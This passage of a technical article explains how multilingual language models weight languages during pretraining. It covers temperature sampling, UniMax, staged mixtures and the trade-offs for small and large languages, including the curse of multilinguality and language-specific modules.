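The formula determines only how often each language's text is repeated relative to the others. The number of passes also depends on the length of training. Conneau and colleagues trained XLM-RoBERTa for 1.5 million steps of 8,192 sequences each, or 12.3 billion sequences in total. If each sequence was 512 tokens long, as is usual for models of this kind, the model processed about 6.3 trillion tokens. By that estimate, it went over its English text roughly three times, its Swahili text on the order of a hundred times, and its Xhosa text, which is about 0.1 GiB, roughly a thousand times.

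Later experiments suggest that most of those passes taught the model little. Le Scao (2023), in *Scaling multilingual language models under constrained data*, used more than 400 training runs to measure the effect of repeating text when new text runs out. Up to four passes were almost as good as the same amount of new text, and performance on later tasks was no different. Further passes still helped, but the gains eventually shrank to zero.

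Those results may not carry over exactly to XLM-RoBERTa. Le Scao asked about repeating a whole training set, whereas temperature sampling repeats the small languages among large amounts of other text. A masked model can also learn more from a repeated sentence than a next-token model can, because training can hide different words each time. But a hundred passes is far more than four, and the hundredth probably teaches the model little.

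Repeating a small language's text adds no new information. If a Swahili word occurs in only one sentence of the corpus, a hundred passes show the model that word a hundred times in the same sentence. Nor can repetition add a fact that no Swahili page mentions. It also repeats errors. If a small language's section of the corpus contains pages in the wrong language, the model sees them as often as the correct ones.

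Sampling changes a language's share of training, but not how much text it has. With smoothing, XLM-RoBERTa trains on Swahili about a fifth as often as on English, even though there is less than 1% as much Swahili text.

### Did BigScience reweight any language for BLOOM?

The strongest evidence that BigScience did not repeat text from small languages is its training log, *tr11 176B ML*. The log records that the first pass over the data ended on June 28, 2022, after 325 billion tokens. It recommends the checkpoint from about that point to anyone who wants a version of BLOOM guaranteed to have been trained on the data only once. BigScience could not have offered that guarantee if it had been repeating the Swahili or Yoruba text during that pass.

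The published shares also suggest that BLOOM did not use temperature sampling. The notes list Swahili at 0.02% of the data and Yoruba at 0.006%, close to their shares of ROOTS by bytes. With an exponent of 0.3, Swahili would have received around 1%. This is weaker evidence, since the list may describe the corpus before any sampling.

The training script reads a file of dataset ratios whose name refers to the Niger-Congo languages, but the notes do not include the file's contents. A similar file in BigScience's *catalogue_data* (2022), a set of scripts for preparing the corpus, gives each dataset a ratio between 0 and 1. If those ratios are the fraction of each dataset to keep, they could shrink a dataset but not repeat it. BigScience may therefore have trimmed some sources, but it is unlikely to have given any language extra passes.

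BigScience gives two accounts of how it weighted languages for the tokenizer, and they seem to conflict. According to *BLOOM*, the team built the vocabulary with the same sampling ratios per language as the training data. But on the model card, BigScience (2022) states that it used "alpha-weighting per language" on part of a preliminary version of the corpus, which sounds like the exponent rule. If the training data had natural shares, the two accounts agree only if α was 1, which leaves the shares unchanged. One of them is probably out of date. Either way, the weighting on the card applies to the vocabulary, so it is not evidence that BigScience reweighted the text BLOOM learned from.

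BigScience kept training BLOOM after the first pass through ROOTS, because research published during the run suggested that large models benefit from more data than developers had thought. *BLOOM* reports 25 billion repeated tokens, on top of the roughly 341 billion in ROOTS. The training log implies about 40 billion, because the final checkpoint came 9,624 steps after the first pass ended, at about 4.2 million tokens per step. The most likely explanation for the difference is that BigScience held back about 5% of ROOTS for validation, so the first pass covered 325 billion tokens rather than 341 billion. Either way, BigScience repeated only a small part of the corpus, and nothing suggests that this part favoured small languages.

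This leaves very little training text for the smallest languages. In the public discussion thread *BLOOM training languages inconsistencies*, BigScience member Niklas estimated that BLOOM had been trained on about 68,200 tokens of Chitumbuka. That would be about 2,500 sentences if Chitumbuka words took as few tokens as English words, but they probably take more. Niklas guessed that the corpus accidentally included more German or Japanese than Chitumbuka.

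XLM-RoBERTa's exponent would not have suited ROOTS. It would have reduced the corpus's ratio of English to Swahili from about 2,050 to 10, with each Swahili text appearing about 200 times as often as an English one. Each Chitumbuka text would have appeared 33,000 times as often as an English one, and the model would have memorised the hundred or so pages of Chitumbuka long before it had seen all the English text.

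BigScience could have used a milder form of upsampling, though. The Niger-Congo languages together make up 0.035% of the data, so three more passes over all their text would have lengthened training by only about 0.1%. According to Le Scao's results, those passes would have helped nearly as much as new text. The benefit might still have been small, since four passes over the Chitumbuka text would total less than 300,000 tokens.

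### Where the rule came from

Google released mBERT in November 2018 with the formula for temperature sampling, which it called exponentially smoothed weighting. Accounts of the method often credit research on machine translation instead. For example, *Investigating Multilingual NMT Representations at Scale* (2019) states the rule with *T* and cites *Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation in the Wild* (Arivazhagan, Bapna and colleagues, July 2019) as its source. That paper can't have been the first use, but translation research did supply the word "temperature" and a large test of what happens at the two extremes.

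Arivazhagan and colleagues faced a more severe imbalance when they trained a single model to translate between English and 102 other languages, using 25 billion sentence pairs from the web. The largest language had about 2 billion pairs and the smallest about 35,000, a ratio of roughly 57,000 to 1. With that much data, training may end before the model has seen every pair in the largest languages even once.

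One version of the shared model was trained on the natural distribution and another with every language pair equally likely, and both were compared with separate models for each pair. With equal sampling, the shared model beat the separate models by large margins on small languages, especially when translating into English, but it was significantly worse on large languages. With the natural distribution, it did better on large languages and worse on small ones than it did with equal sampling. The two versions differed only in how often they drew each language, so the sampling rule must have caused the difference.

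*Evaluating the Cross-Lingual Effectiveness of Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2019) uses a temperature, T, to choose a point between those extremes. T = 1 samples languages in proportion to their data, T = 100 gives them almost equal shares, and the paper uses T = 5 as a balance. When the largest language has 57,000 times as many sentences as the smallest, a temperature of 100 makes the largest only 12% more likely to be sampled. A temperature of 5 makes it about nine times as likely, but each sentence in the smallest language then appears about 6,400 times as often as one in the largest. In the other notation, T = 5 is an exponent of 0.2, which gives a flatter distribution than the setting for either mBERT or XLM-RoBERTa.

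## How much extra weight should small languages get?

Extra training on small languages takes training away from large ones, so no sampling rule is best for every language. Facebook and Google both settled on an exponent of 0.3 after tests on fairly small models. Later work found that this setting makes large models overfit the smallest languages, and that developers who care mostly about English or Russian do better with little or no reweighting.

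### Where 0.3 came from

Conneau and colleagues chose XLM-RoBERTa's exponent, α, by varying it in a smaller model trained on Wikipedia text in 100 languages. Raising the exponent improved the model's average score in English and French, which represented high-resource languages, but lowered its average in Swahili and Urdu, which represented low-resource ones. Varying the exponent used to build the vocabulary produced a similar trade-off.

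"Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale", the XLM-RoBERTa paper, reports that a sampling exponent of 0.3 gave the best "overall performance" but doesn't define the term. It was probably XNLI accuracy averaged over English, French, German, Russian, Chinese, Swahili and Urdu. Every such test included those seven languages, and elsewhere the paper gives an overall XNLI score for a model trained on those seven alone. If that was the measure, most of the average came from large languages, and languages with much less text than Swahili had no influence on the choice, although the exponent changes their share of training the most.

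Google also chose an exponent of 0.3 for mT5, a family of models covering 101 languages. According to *mT5* (2020), Google tried the exponents earlier models had used, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, and found 0.3 a reasonable compromise between high-resource and low-resource languages.

Developers still use an exponent of 0.3 by default. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) applies it to as many as 200 languages. Others choose an exponent that gives a language a target share of the training data. For a corpus of English and Southeast Asian languages, *Equity with Efficiency* (2026) uses a temperature of 1.21 (an exponent of 0.83) because that lowers English's share from 94.3% to 89.7%, the same as in the training data of Meta's Llama 2.

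### When repetition starts to hurt

The main objection to a fixed exponent is that it can repeat tiny corpora far too often. Chung, Constant and colleagues (2023), in *UniMax*, calculated that with an exponent of 0.3 and mT5's trillion-token budget, a model trains on the text of the smallest languages in its corpus, mC4, more than 100 times. They also pointed out that earlier comparisons of exponents had used models with at most a billion parameters, which might be too small to show the harm from repetition.

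To check, they trained models with 1.2, 3.7 and 13 billion parameters and tracked how well each predicted Yoruba text left out of training. When a model overfits, these predictions get worse even as its predictions on the training text improve. After 250,000 steps with an exponent of 0.3, the smallest model showed no obvious overfitting, the middle one showed a little and the largest showed a lot. In a run four times as long, the smallest model also began to overfit after about 300,000 steps.

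Returning to the natural distribution would leave the model with too little Yoruba text to learn the language well. A single exponent controls the sampling of every language. A value that strikes a sensible balance between English and Chinese also determines how often the Yoruba text is repeated in training, and there may be no value that suits both.

Overfitting in one language might also harm the others. Chung and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which repeating 0.1% of the training data 100 times reduced performance as much as halving the model's size. They add that heavy repetition makes a model more likely to memorise private information. The experiments in which up to four passes over the same text were nearly as good as new text suggest a limit much lower than 100 passes.

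### Capping the number of passes

Chung and colleagues proposed a rule called UniMax, which limits repetition directly. The developer sets a training budget and a maximum number of passes, *N*, and then allocates the budget as follows:

1. Sort the languages from the least text to the most.
2. Take the smallest language and divide the remaining budget by the number of languages still waiting, including this one.
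3. If that equal share would take more than *N* passes over the language's text, allocate exactly *N* passes. Otherwise, allocate the equal share.
4. Subtract the allocation from the budget and move on to the next language.

For example, in the earlier mixture of English, German, Urdu and Swahili, with the same 374.7 GiB budget and a cap of four passes, an equal share would be 93.7 GiB per language. That would take 59 passes over Swahili's 1.6 GiB, so the cap limits Swahili to 6.4 GiB. The other three would then get 122.8 GiB each, but Urdu has only 5.7 GiB of text, so it also reaches the cap and gets 22.8 GiB. German and English split the remaining 345.5 GiB equally.

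| | Share with α = 0.3 | Passes | Share with UniMax | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 46.5% | 0.6 | 46.1% | 0.6 |
| German | 29.6% | 1.7 | 46.1% | 2.6 |
| Urdu | 14.2% | 9 | 6.1% | 4 |
| Swahili | 9.7% | 23 | 1.7% | 4 |

English gets almost the same share under both rules. UniMax takes training away from Urdu and Swahili and gives it to German.

Chung and colleagues list shares that follow a similar pattern for a real corpus, an updated version of mC4, with mT5's full training budget and apparently a cap of one pass. UniMax gives each of the 21 largest languages, including English and Greek, 3.22% of the training. An exponent of 0.3 would give English 5.75% and Greek 1.54%. But UniMax also lowers Swahili's share from 0.51% to 0.09%, and Yoruba's from 0.24% to 0.01%.

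The result depends on the length of training. With an eighth of the budget, a single pass over the Swahili data takes up a larger part of the run, and Swahili's share is 0.72%, more than it gets with an exponent of 0.3. Temperature sampling would give Swahili the same share in both runs.

### Does UniMax work better?

Chung and colleagues compared the rules at the shorter training length with a cap of one pass. One of their tests was TyDi QA, a set of reading-comprehension questions in nine languages. They fine-tuned each model on examples in all nine. Native speakers wrote the questions from scratch in each language, so the test avoids the translation errors that affect XNLI.

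| Sampling rule | 1.2 billion parameters | 3.7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural distribution | 80.1 | 82.0 | 83.3 |
| α = 0.3 | 81.7 | 83.4 | 83.9 |
| UniMax | 82.2 | 84.0 | 84.4 |

(The paper's table of scores by language seems to have its averages in the wrong order. The ones above match the scores for the individual languages.)

UniMax beat the exponent of 0.3 by about half a point at every size. But in the largest model, Bengali's 2.9-point improvement made up more than half of the net gain across the nine languages, while Russian, Arabic, Finnish and Telugu got slightly worse. UniMax also did better on translation at all three sizes. On zero-shot XNLI, which was run only on the smallest model, the two rules scored 78.3% and 78.2%, compared with 74.8% for the natural distribution. Both kinds of reweighting helped on these tests, and the choice between them mattered less.

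English scores barely fell with UniMax. The largest model scored 79.1 on the English questions when English made up 47.7% of its training, as in the natural distribution, and 78.1 when UniMax cut that share to about 1%. Chung and colleagues credit transfer from the other languages with keeping the drop small.

TyDi QA can't show whether the cap is good for the smallest languages, because the smallest language in the test, Swahili, ranks 62nd of 107 in the corpus. The Yoruba predictions showed no overfitting with UniMax, but each rule used its own vocabulary, so the prediction scores can't be used to rank the rules.

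The experiments also don't establish what the cap should be. The smallest model averaged 82.2 with one pass, 81.5 with up to five and 81.8 with up to ten. These differences are small and have no clear pattern. A survey, *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), warns that the cap needs careful tuning because a poor choice can hurt large languages.

### Changing the mixture during training

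A developer can also limit repetition by introducing small languages late. Choi, Xin and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Order Matters in the Presence of Dataset Imbalance for Multilingual Learning* by training a 13-billion-parameter model on English alone, then on a mix of English, Hindi, Gujarati, Swahili and Scottish Gaelic sampled with an exponent of 0.3.

Their corpus had 16,745 times as much English as Gaelic. At that exponent, each Gaelic text comes up about 900 times as often as an English one. A model trained on all five languages from the start therefore overfits Gaelic long before it has finished learning English. If the model trains on English first, the stage that includes Gaelic can be much shorter.

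Starting with English improved predictions in Gujarati, Swahili and Gaelic compared with a fixed mixture, and slightly improved them in English. Choi and colleagues had to restart the learning rate (the size of each update to the parameters) between the stages, so they also restarted it halfway through a fixed-mixture run. The restart helped, but less than starting with English did. They also tried UniMax, which did no better than sampling with an exponent of 0.3 on these five languages.

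The benefit seems to be specific to small languages. In translation experiments, training on French first helped Romanian and Hindi, which had little text, but had no effect on Chinese, which had plenty. When Choi and colleagues lengthened the English-only stage while keeping the total length of training fixed, the three small languages improved further, but English and Hindi got worse.

Marone, Weller and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to far more languages in *mmBERT*. They trained the model in three stages, each time adding languages and making the mix of languages more even.

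| Stage | Tokens | Languages | Exponent | English share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 trillion | 60 | 0.7 | 34.5% |
| 2 | 600 billion | 110 | 0.5 | 12.1% |
| 3 | 100 billion | 1,833 | 0.3 | 10.2% |

The values 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, which the paper calls temperatures, are exponents in the sense used here, because lowering them makes the mix of languages more even. They apply only to the multilingual web text, because most of the English came from separate, higher-quality sources. Marone and colleagues also ran two other versions of the last stage, one with more English and one with 110 languages, and merged all three into the final model.

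They wanted to avoid more than about five passes over the smaller languages. They also expected a model already trained on Icelandic to learn Faroese, a close relative, from little text. They fine-tuned in English, then tested reading comprehension in two languages that first appear in the third stage. The full version of that stage scored 12.1 F1 points higher than the 110-language version in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia, and 15.4 points higher in Faroese.

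Those gains show that a model can learn something useful about a language in the last 3% of its training, but not that adding the language late is better than adding it early. The comparison is with a model whose training data never deliberately included the language. Marone and colleagues did not train a version with a fixed mixture, so the effect of the schedule itself is unknown.

*Language Exposure Matters* (Hwang, Edman and Fraser, October 2026) found that models did worse when trained on the dominant language first than when all the text was shuffled together. The models had about 110 million parameters and were trained on 100 million tokens of English, Dutch and Chinese Wikipedia. In the dominant-first runs, training began with the dominant language alone and then used equal amounts of all three. Shuffling gave better results in all 15 mixtures that had one dominant language. When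 English made up 80% of the text, the average Dutch score was 46.6 with shuffling and 40.8 with English first.

This doesn't necessarily contradict Choi and colleagues. Starting with one language had helped Gaelic in large part by reducing repetition, but it could not do so in Hwang and colleagues' experiment, where both orders made ten passes over every text. Hwang and colleagues also carried the learning-rate schedule over from the first stage to the second, and Choi and colleagues had found that a model learns new languages very slowly if the learning rate has already fallen.

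Hwang and colleagues also found that the equal mixture did not score best, even when all three languages counted equally in the score. It averaged 46.23, and nine of the 15 shuffled mixtures with a dominant language beat it. The best, with 60% Dutch, scored 46.67. But they trained only one model per mixture, and the best of 15 attempts will often beat a single baseline by chance.

### Why Gamayun's developers kept the natural distribution

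Gamayun is a 1.5-billion-parameter next-token model for 12 languages, with a focus on Russian. Its developers tested UniMax and exponents of 0.7 and 0.3, the values used for mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa, but rejected all three.

*Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) reports the results as perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. A perplexity of 7 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. The developers trained each test model on nearly 50 billion tokens of Wikipedia text.

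| | Natural distribution | α = 0.7 (T = 1.43) | α = 0.3 (T = 3.33) | UniMax, up to 6 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7.37 | 7.47 | 8.42 | 8.68 |
| Russian | 5.68 | 5.86 | 6.01 | 6.14 |
| French | 6.52 | 6.63 | 6.78 | 7.05 |
| German | 7.77 | 7.82 | 8.34 | 8.72 |
| Arabic | 6.17 | 6.05 | 5.88 | 6.15 |
| Bulgarian | 6.59 | 6.30 | 5.92 | 6.68 |
| Thai | 3.86 | 3.55 | 3.22 | 3.87 |

The original labels the last language "Te", the usual code for Telugu. Thai is more likely, because it is one of Gamayun's 12 languages and Telugu isn't.

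Each step towards a flatter mixture worsened results in the four large languages and improved them in the other three. An exponent of 0.3 raised perplexity by 14% in English and lowered it by 17% in Thai. The developers cared most about English and Russian, so they kept the natural distribution.

UniMax did worse than an exponent of 0.3 in all seven languages, and it beat the natural distribution only in Arabic, by a negligible amount. Its equal shares may have helped languages that the table leaves out, such as Italian and Portuguese. Even so, this result is much less favourable than the one Chung and colleagues reported.

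The two studies also seem to differ on how much performance in English drops, probably in part because they measured different things. One measured perplexity, which directly reflects how much English text the model has seen. Chung and colleagues measured accuracy after fine-tuning on a task, where a model can make up for some of the missing English with skills it learned in other languages.

Gamayun's developers changed the language mixture during training in the opposite direction from mmBERT's. English made up about 37% of the tokens in the first stage and about 70% in the second. The two-stage model caught up in English with a model trained on over 70% English throughout, and kept its lead over that model in the other languages.

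The quality of the text, as well as its language, may have contributed to that result. The second stage cut the noisy mC4 corpus from 64% of the mixture to 16% and used more high-quality English. mmBERT's training also moved to cleaner text in its later stages, so neither experiment isolates the effect of the language mix.

### Which languages count?

The best sampling rule in Gamayun's table depends on which languages are averaged. The natural distribution is best for the four large languages, while an exponent of 0.3 is best for Arabic, Bulgarian and Thai, lowering perplexity by about 11% on average. If all seven languages count equally, an exponent of 0.7 is best, with perplexity about 1% lower than under the natural distribution.

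Conneau and colleagues probably also weighted seven languages equally, but they chose an exponent of 0.3. Their languages, model and test were all different, so the best exponent for one project may not be best for another, even if both developers value their languages equally.

Counting every language equally is a choice that gives a Welsh speaker far more weight than a Hindi speaker. Chung and colleagues compared each language's share of mT5's training with its share of the world's native speakers. The training share ranged from a seventh of the speaker share to more than 900 times the speaker share. The five most underrepresented languages were Chinese, Punjabi, Yoruba, Bengali and Hindi.

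Changing the exponent can't correct this. In the updated mC4, Chinese gets 1.93% of training under the natural distribution, 2.21% with an exponent of 0.3, and 0.93% if all 107 languages and script variants have equal shares. A flatter mixture would help Yoruba but reduce Chinese's share. To give speakers equal weight, a developer would have to set the shares from population figures and limit the number of passes over the data for languages like Yoruba that have many speakers but little text.

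## What does each added language cost the others?

A sampling rule divides training among languages, but the languages all share one set of parameters. Adding a language can help the others, because what a model learns about Spanish grammar is useful for Catalan. It can also hurt them by leaving less of the model's limited capacity for each. Beyond a certain point, average performance falls as more languages are added to a model of fixed size, which Conneau and colleagues called the curse of multilinguality.

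Later experiments confirm the curse of multilinguality in small models. In models with a billion parameters or more, the loss in performance on the existing languages depends mainly on how much their training is reduced to make room for new ones, and it can be close to zero.

### From 7 languages to 100

Conneau and colleagues trained models of BERT's size on Wikipedia text in 7, 15, 30, 60 and 100 languages. Going from 7 to 15 languages improved XNLI scores, especially in Swahili and Urdu. Beyond 15, scores fell in every language. The XNLI average was 71.8% with 7 languages and 67.7% with 100. Models trained on web text followed the same trend.

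If the cause was a shortage of parameters, a larger model should do better. Conneau and colleagues therefore lengthened the model's vectors as they added languages, from 768 numbers with 7 languages to 960 with 30 and 1,152 with 100. The 30-language model caught up with the 7-language one, but the 100-language model still lagged. By the usual formula, the models had about 200, 277 and 364 million parameters, so their size had not quite doubled while the number of languages grew 14-fold. Conneau and colleagues attributed the remaining gap to the vocabulary, which stayed at 150,000 tokens.

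*Lifting the Curse of Multilinguality by Pre-training Modular Transformers* (Pfeiffer, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) points out a more basic problem with the original comparison. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so models with more languages trained on less text in each. Their scores might have dropped for that reason, even if they had enough capacity for all their languages.

### Too little text or too little room?

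Pfeiffer and colleagues trained models on 13, 30, 60 and 75 languages from CC-100 in two ways. First they trained every model for 125,000 steps. Then they trained the models with more languages for longer, up to 269,000 steps, so that each of the original 13 languages supplied the same number of examples every time. Ordinary models, which share all their parameters across languages, got worse as languages were added in both cases, so the decline can't be due only to seeing fewer examples of each language.

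Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023), in *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, measured the effect separately for languages with little text and languages with a lot. They trained 1,989 single-language models in 252 languages, using 1 million, 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion tokens where that much text existed. They then trained 8,454 multilingual models, each on one target language and ten others. They added the other languages' text without reducing the target language's, and kept the target language's tokenizer the same, so a worse vocabulary could not have caused any decline.

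Each result is expressed as an amount of text. If a multilingual model trained on 1 million tokens of Welsh predicts Welsh as well as a Welsh-only model trained on 1.2 million, the other languages helped as much as 20% more Welsh text would have.

| Text in the target language | Effect in the smallest models | Effect in the largest models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | like adding up to 12% | like adding up to 33% |
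| 1 billion tokens | like removing 88% | like removing 63% |

The gains in the first row are for the most favourable mixtures, and the losses in the second are for models given another billion tokens in other languages. For languages with 10 million tokens, adding that much text in other languages helped slightly in the largest models and hurt in the rest.

Adding text in other languages helps small languages, but much less than adding the same amount of text in the small language itself. In the largest models, 100 million tokens of other languages helped only as much as 330,000 more tokens (about three novels) in the target language. Raising the amount of other text to a billion tokens brought no further improvement.

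The main weakness is the small size of the models, the largest of which had 46 million parameters, about a twelfth as many as the larger XLM-RoBERTa. Chang and colleagues acknowledged that bigger models would be less likely to run out of capacity, but argued that a model big enough for dozens of high-resource languages would be too big to be practical. Later experiments have mostly been more favorable to multilingual models.

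### What happens in larger models?

While planning BLOOM, BigScience compared design choices in models of around a billion parameters, including a multilingual model and an English-only one (Le Scao, Wang and colleagues, 2022, *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?*). This comparison can measure how sharing a model with other languages affects English, but not how much adding a 47th language would reduce performance in the other 46. BLOOM was also more than a hundred times larger than the test models.

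Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*. They trained next-token models with 1.1 and 3 billion parameters and first tested whether more English makes a model worse at other languages. With 30 languages and a fixed total of 100 billion tokens, performance in the other languages held steady until English made up about 40% of the text, then declined. When the other languages kept a fixed 90 billion tokens and English was added to that, their performance held steady even with English at 60%. The decline in the first case therefore came from the loss of text in the other languages, since adding English without removing that text did no measurable harm.

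They then raised the number of other languages from 25 to 400 in the 3-billion-parameter model, keeping English at 40 billion of the 100 billion tokens. They measured loss, the logarithm of perplexity. Lower is better, and a rise of 0.01 means about 1% more perplexity.

| Languages besides English | English loss, natural distribution | English loss, α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.678 | 2.675 |
| 100 | 2.682 | 2.687 |
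| 400 | 2.678 | 2.707 |

Under the natural distribution, English loss didn't rise and the average loss for the other languages was stable. With the flatter mixture, which used an exponent of 0.3, English loss rose slightly and the average for the other languages rose more, by up to about 0.1. Foroutan and colleagues attribute the problem to limited model capacity and to sampling rules that give too much weight to small, noisy corpora, rather than to the number of languages in itself.

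It is hard to explain why English benchmark scores in these experiments were about seven points higher under the natural distribution than with α = 0.3, even with 25 languages, where the losses were almost identical. Foroutan and colleagues credit transfer from related languages such as German and French, which get more text under the natural distribution, but transfer that useful should also have lowered the English loss.

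Another experiment added languages in stages, starting with English or with four large languages. Every schedule ended at about the same loss for the remaining languages, so staging did not reduce competition.

### A formula for the cost

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, turned the trade-off into a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from the size of a model and its training data. To fit it they trained models with 10 million to 8 billion parameters on 12 mixtures of 4 to 50 languages, with an equal share for every language. For a model with *N* parameters and *K* languages, each supplying *D* tokens, they predict a loss of

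$$L = L_{\min} + A\,N^{-\alpha}K^{\phi} + B\,D^{-\beta}K^{\psi}$$

Here α is a fitted constant, unrelated to the sampling exponent. $L_{\min}$ is the loss that no amount of training could remove. The second term is the loss due to limited capacity, and the third is the loss due to limited text. A positive φ means that extra languages use up capacity, and a negative ψ means that they make up for missing text, as transfer should.

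The fit gave φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04, so both effects are mild. Quadrupling the number of languages, with model size and text per language held fixed, raises the capacity term by 16% and lowers the text term by 5%.

The formula also shows how much the model and its training text must grow to add languages without making any of them worse. Suppose the number of languages grows by a factor of *r*. The capacity term returns to its old value if the model grows by a factor of $r^{\phi/\alpha}$, and the text term returns to its old value if the total text grows by a factor of $r^{1+\psi/\beta}$. Four times as many languages would need 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the text. Each language then has about a third less text than before, and transfer makes up the difference.

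Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so it grows by a factor of 3.8. Training four separate models, each for a quarter of the languages, would take 4 times as much compute as training one of them. By this estimate, sharing a model saves very little training compute, but it saves far more storage because one model 1.4 times the size replaces four.

Longpre and colleagues found that a larger model reduces the penalty more than extra training text does. But their formula also suggests that the widened 100-language model fell short partly because it was trained on too little text. Going from 7 languages to 100 without a penalty would take about 1.9 times the parameters and 7 times the text. Conneau and colleagues had supplied 1.8 times the parameters but apparently no extra training. The comparison is rough, because ATLAS covers next-token models with at most 50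 languages. The formula also calls for nearly three times the text at 30 languages, yet widening alone was enough there.

### Why do the results differ?

*Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (October 2026) helps to reconcile these findings. A team at Paderborn University trained models on 1, 12, 50 and 200 languages, and compared them at points where each of the original languages had supplied the same amount of text. Going from 12 languages to 200 raised ordinary models' loss on the original 12 by an average of 0.080, which is an increase of about 8% in perplexity.

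The penalty depended on how long the model had been trained. Among the models with 590 million parameters, the 200-language version was better at first and worse later. Early on, a model has trained on little text in any language, so what it learns from other languages is valuable. Later it has already learned most of what carries over from them, and it runs short of capacity. Chang and colleagues had found the same contrast by amount of data, with other languages helping those that had a million tokens and hurting those that had a billion.

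| | Largest model | Languages | Text for each original language as others join | Effect on the original languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conneau and colleagues | about 360 million | 7 to 100 | falls | better up to 15, then worse |
| Pfeiffer and colleagues | about 270 million | 13 to 75 | falls or stays fixed | worse either way |
| Chang and colleagues | 46 million | 1 to 11 | stays fixed | small languages better, large ones worse |
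| Foroutan and colleagues | 3 billion | 25 to 400 | falls or stays fixed | little change, or slightly worse with α = 0.3 |
| Longpre and colleagues | 8 billion | 4 to 50 | falls | worse, but less so in larger models |
| *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* | 590 million | 12 to 200 | stays fixed | better early, worse later |

(The Pfeiffer row describes the ordinary models, and the last row the models without experts.)

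Token budgets explain part of the disagreement. Longpre and colleagues report that longer training shrinks the penalty, while the Paderborn team found that it creates one. In ATLAS, a 50-language model and a single-language model process the same total number of tokens, so each language in the 50-language model has a fiftieth of the text. Longer training relieves that shortage. The Paderborn comparison has no such shortage, so the penalty arises only because the languages share the model's limited capacity, a problem that gets worse as training continues.

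Sampling explains much of the rest. Under the natural distribution, Foroutan and colleagues' last 200 languages made up very little of the training mixture, because their text came from FineWeb2, which has very little text in most of its languages. Adding languages that make up so little of the training is bound to look harmless. With α = 0.3, small languages take up a noticeable share, and both Foroutan's group and the Paderborn team found a modest penalty at that setting.

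The same difference affects estimates of how much computing expansion takes. Going from 50 languages to 200 takes 3.8 times the computing under the ATLAS formula, but the Paderborn team restored the original average with 1.92 times. Longpre and colleagues gave each new language as much training as an old one, whereas the 150 languages that the Paderborn team added had less text and received less training. Keeping the text per original language constant took 1.75 times the computing in the Paderborn models, so competition for model capacity added only about 10% to that.

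Length of training relative to model size probably matters too. Foroutan and colleagues' larger model trained on about 33 tokens per parameter. The Paderborn models had processed between 54 and 92 by the end of training, so they had more time to use up their capacity. This difference is too small to be the whole explanation, but the one between XLM-RoBERTa and BLOOM is far larger. The larger XLM-RoBERTa processed an estimated 11,000 tokens per parameter and BLOOM about two. Even allowing for repeated text, and for the fact that XLM-RoBERTa predicts only about one token in seven, competition for capacity was probably a much bigger problem for XLM-RoBERTa. BLOOM had spare capacity but almost no text in its smallest languages.

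Crowding did not ruin XLM-RoBERTa either. Conneau and colleagues report that it performed about as well as RoBERTa, an English-only model, on a standard set of English tests. Those tests involve fine-tuning, which may hide some effects of crowding that a direct measure of text prediction would reveal.

### Which languages help each other?

When a language has little text, related languages usually help it most. In Chang and colleagues' best case, adding ten similar languages helped a language as much as having 33% more text of its own, compared with 22% for ten dissimilar languages. Grammatical similarity accounted for 24.2% of the variation in performance. Adding geographic distance and shared vocabulary to the analysis raised that only to 26.4%, which is consistent with the Fake-English experiments.

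For languages with plenty of text, adding similar languages hurt performance slightly more than adding dissimilar ones. Chang and colleagues call this surprising and don't explain it.

Longpre and colleagues tested pairs of languages using models with 2 billion parameters. They trained one model on a single target language and another on an equal mix of that language and a second one, then measured how much training the mixed model needed to match the single-language model. A score of zero means the added language did not change the amount of target-language text required. The average was −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't, so a typical added language slowed learning. English was among the five most helpful added languages for 19 of 30 languages, and French for 16.

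They measured only 80 or 90 of these scores directly and predicted the others from fine-tuning runs that needed less compute. The advantage of a shared script may also come partly from grammar and borrowed words, which languages with the same script often share. Help was not always mutual. Across all pairs, how much one language helped another did not predict how much it was helped in return, although closely related pairs such as French and Spanish tended to help each other about equally.

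Foroutan and colleagues tested whether Slavic languages would gain more from Russian than from English. The two were about equally useful until they made up more than half of the training data. Beyond that, when the smaller languages had little text of their own, Russian was slightly better. A mixture of English and Russian worked better than either one alone.

### Giving languages their own parameters

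If languages compete for a model's capacity, one remedy is to reserve some for each. Pfeiffer and colleagues did this in a model called X-MOD. Its layers are mostly shared, but each contains a small module for every language, and text passes only through the module for its own language. Each language's modules total about 7 million parameters, compared with 270 million shared parameters.

X-MOD held its performance as the number of languages grew, and even improved slightly. With 60 languages it beat an ordinary model that does the same amount of computing per sentence:

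| Task | X-MOD | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| Picking out names, average F1 | 62.8 | 58.8 |
| Question answering (XQuAD), average | 72.8 | 70.4 |
| XNLI, French | 77.6% | 75.6% |
| XNLI, Swahili | 66.9% | 62.1% |

The two models in this comparison use the same amount of computing, but X-MOD is more than twice the size of the ordinary model on disk because its sixty sets of modules add about 420 million parameters. The user also has to know which language a text is in. With only 13 languages and a short training run, X-MOD was slightly worse than the ordinary model, because each module had little training.

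When Pfeiffer and colleagues trained an ordinary model first and added modules afterwards, the modules didn't repair the damage. But when a model had modules from the start, they could add new languages later without affecting the old ones, by freezing the shared layers and training only a new module and new token vectors. On XNLI, languages added this way did as well as languages present from the beginning.

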